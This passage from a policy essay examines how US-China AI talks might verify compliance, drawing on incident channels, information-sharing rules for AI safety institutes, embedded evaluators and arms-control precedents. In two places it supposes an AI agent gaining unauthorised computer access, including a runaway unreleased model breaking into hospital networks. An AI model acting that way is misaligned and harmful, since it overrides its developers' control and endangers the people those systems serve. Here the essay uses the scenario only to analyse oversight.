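The incident channel has more practical promise, but much of it is undecided. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements don't cover who would staff it or what would happen after a warning. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then need to agree how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. He thinks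 a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. He also expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

Suppose an American company loses control of an unreleased model, which starts breaking into Chinese hospital networks. To give the Chinese defenders a useful warning, the American government would have to explain what the model is doing and how to block it. That would also reveal what the model can do, and perhaps which safeguard failed, at the moment when its capabilities looked most alarming.

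In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), Lara Thurnherr of King's College London considered a friendlier version of this problem, in which the British and American AI safety institutes decide what information to give similar institutes in other countries. She asked whether each kind of information was a company's property, and whether it could advance AI capabilities or harm national security if it leaked. The institutes would share information by default if the answer to both questions was clearly no, withhold it by default if the answer to either was clearly yes, and decide case by case if the answers were uncertain.

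| Default | Examples |
|---|---|
| Share | Definitions of an AI incident, standards for testing and risk management, testing software |
| Decide case by case | Detailed test methods, forecasts of capability, test results once a model is on sale |
| Withhold from the network | Detailed reports of cyber incidents at leading companies, test results before release, access to unreleased models, model weights |

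Detailed test methods are risky to share because they include techniques for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities. Detailed cyber incident reports may show a thief where a company is weak. Thurnherr would therefore withhold much of what a rival would most want in a warning, even from a network that includes allies, though she says less detailed reports might be safe to share. The talks could begin with her first category. Agreeing on what counts as an incident would expose almost nothing and would fill the most obvious gap in the September agreement.

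Governments also have little reason to report an accident that nobody else can see. In April 1986, the Soviet Union announced the Chernobyl disaster only after radiation set off alarms at a Swedish power station two days after the accident. Within five months, states adopted a convention requiring early notification of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. That duty is easier to enforce because fallout crosses borders and other countries can measure it. An AI accident inside a company may leave no trace outside, so a lack of reports would not show that no accident had happened.

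### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Some AI developers have offered to let outsiders see more of their work. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, and he committed Anthropic to this. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

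An embedded evaluator could see unreleased models and notice when a company's account of its training doesn't match its records. This would reduce uncertainty about the gap between public and internal capability, which satellites and product tests can't resolve. The evaluator could also supply the domestic reports that Triolo thinks an incident channel needs.

But a rival government has little reason to trust an evaluator it didn't choose, especially if it can't read the full findings. New START's inspections were convincing because each side sent its own inspectors. It is hard to imagine Chinese inspectors inside Anthropic or American inspectors inside DeepSeek. A more realistic arrangement might have evaluators in each country answer a few agreed yes-or-no questions, with technical checks that make it harder for their own government to dictate the answers. Evaluators would also be a security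 risk, because they are insiders and Ding's case shows how much one insider can take.

So far, neither the talks nor the pledges let either government verify anything about its rival's AI, including how many chips the rival has, how large its training runs are, what its unreleased models can do, whether its companies report their accidents, or whether a person approves its military decisions.

### Assurance, exposure and conditions

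| Arrangement | Assurance it gave | Secrets it exposed | What it needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 agreements | Good for launchers and large radars | Whatever satellites could see anyway | Limits on large, visible objects |
| INF and START inspections | Good at listed sites while inspections lasted | Numbers, sizes and locations, but apparently not designs | Equal rights, detailed procedures, years of cooperation |
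| Chemical Weapons Convention | Good for declared stocks, weak for hidden ones | Apparently little from routine visits | A neutral inspectorate and the host's right to shield other secrets |
| Biological protocol | None, because it never took effect | None | More trust in its protection of secrets than the United States had |
| UN inspections in Iraq | Considerable, until 1998 | Communications of Saddam's security forces | Pressure from the Security Council and inspectors who didn't pass secrets on |
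| 2015 cyber promise | Little | Almost none | A way to detect and attribute theft |
| US-China AI talks, 2026 | None yet | Probably little so far | Definitions, domestic reporting and protection for shared reports |

Reciprocity probably helped keep the missile inspections honest. An American inspector who abused his access at Votkinsk would have invited Soviet retaliation in Utah, and both countries would have lost inspections they valued. Iraq had no inspectors in the United States, so the Americans risked less by spying. An AI agreement between China and the United States could be reciprocal, but one imposed on a weaker third country would lack that protection.

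The successful regimes also checked objects that inspectors could count and that took years to build. Chips and data centres fit this description reasonably well, so an agreement limited to them could borrow a good deal from START. AI capability fits it badly. Inspectors could count covered warheads because one warhead is roughly equivalent to another for a treaty's purposes, which isn't true of AI models.

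Time may be a tighter constraint than technique. It took 16 years to go from accepting satellite monitoring to admitting missile inspectors, and another three to agree on counting warheads under covers. Procedures for inspecting chips could take less time if engineers tested them before diplomats needed them, but governments would still have to accept rival inspectors during the race.
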